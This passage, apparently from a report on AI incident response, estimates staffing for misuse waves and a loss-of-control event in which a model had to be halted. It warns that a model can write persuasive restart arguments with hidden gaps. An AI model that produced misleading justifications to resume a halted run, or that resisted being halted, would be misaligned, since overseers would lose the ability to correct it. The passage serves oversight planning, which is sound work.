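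A model could draft that document in minutes. This is convenient but risky, because a model can easily write a persuasive argument with a gap in it, and a manager who wants the run to continue may not look hard for the gap. It would help to have a second agent, and preferably a second person, argue against the restart. The person who approves the restart should be able to explain the decision without reading from the document.

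### Which staff would still be scarce?

Agents could greatly reduce the need for general reviewers in a misuse wave. In the earlier example, if agents correctly settled nine in ten cases, the company would need four responders instead of 14, the same number as with a temporary restriction. But the remaining cases would be the hardest, and if each took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the company would need seven responders.

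Agents would help less in a loss-of-control event. In the Sunday example, if an agent had prepared a timeline that cut the colleague's assessment from 45 minutes to 15, the model would have stopped after 221 minutes instead of 251. If the engineer had been able to judge the agent's analysis within ten minutes, without waiting for the colleague, the model would have stopped after 151 minutes, and a third of that time would still have been spent reaching the vice president.

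The scarcest people would therefore be those who can tell when an agent's explanation is wrong. They are mostly specialists in model behavior, who are already scarce. Their work might become harder, because they would see only the cases the agents couldn't resolve. Companies would still need an incident commander, someone with the authority to halt a model, and lawyers to decide whom to inform. The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists human oversight of AI tools among its key principles. Such oversight requires people who understand the tools' work.

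Specialists may also become scarcer. Security analysts usually learn the job by sorting routine alerts, and a company that gives all of those to agents will have fewer people ready for promotion in a few years. It could keep some alerts for junior analysts and have them reach their own conclusions before they see the agent's. That would slow the sorting a little, but it would train the analysts and reveal some of the agent's mistakes.
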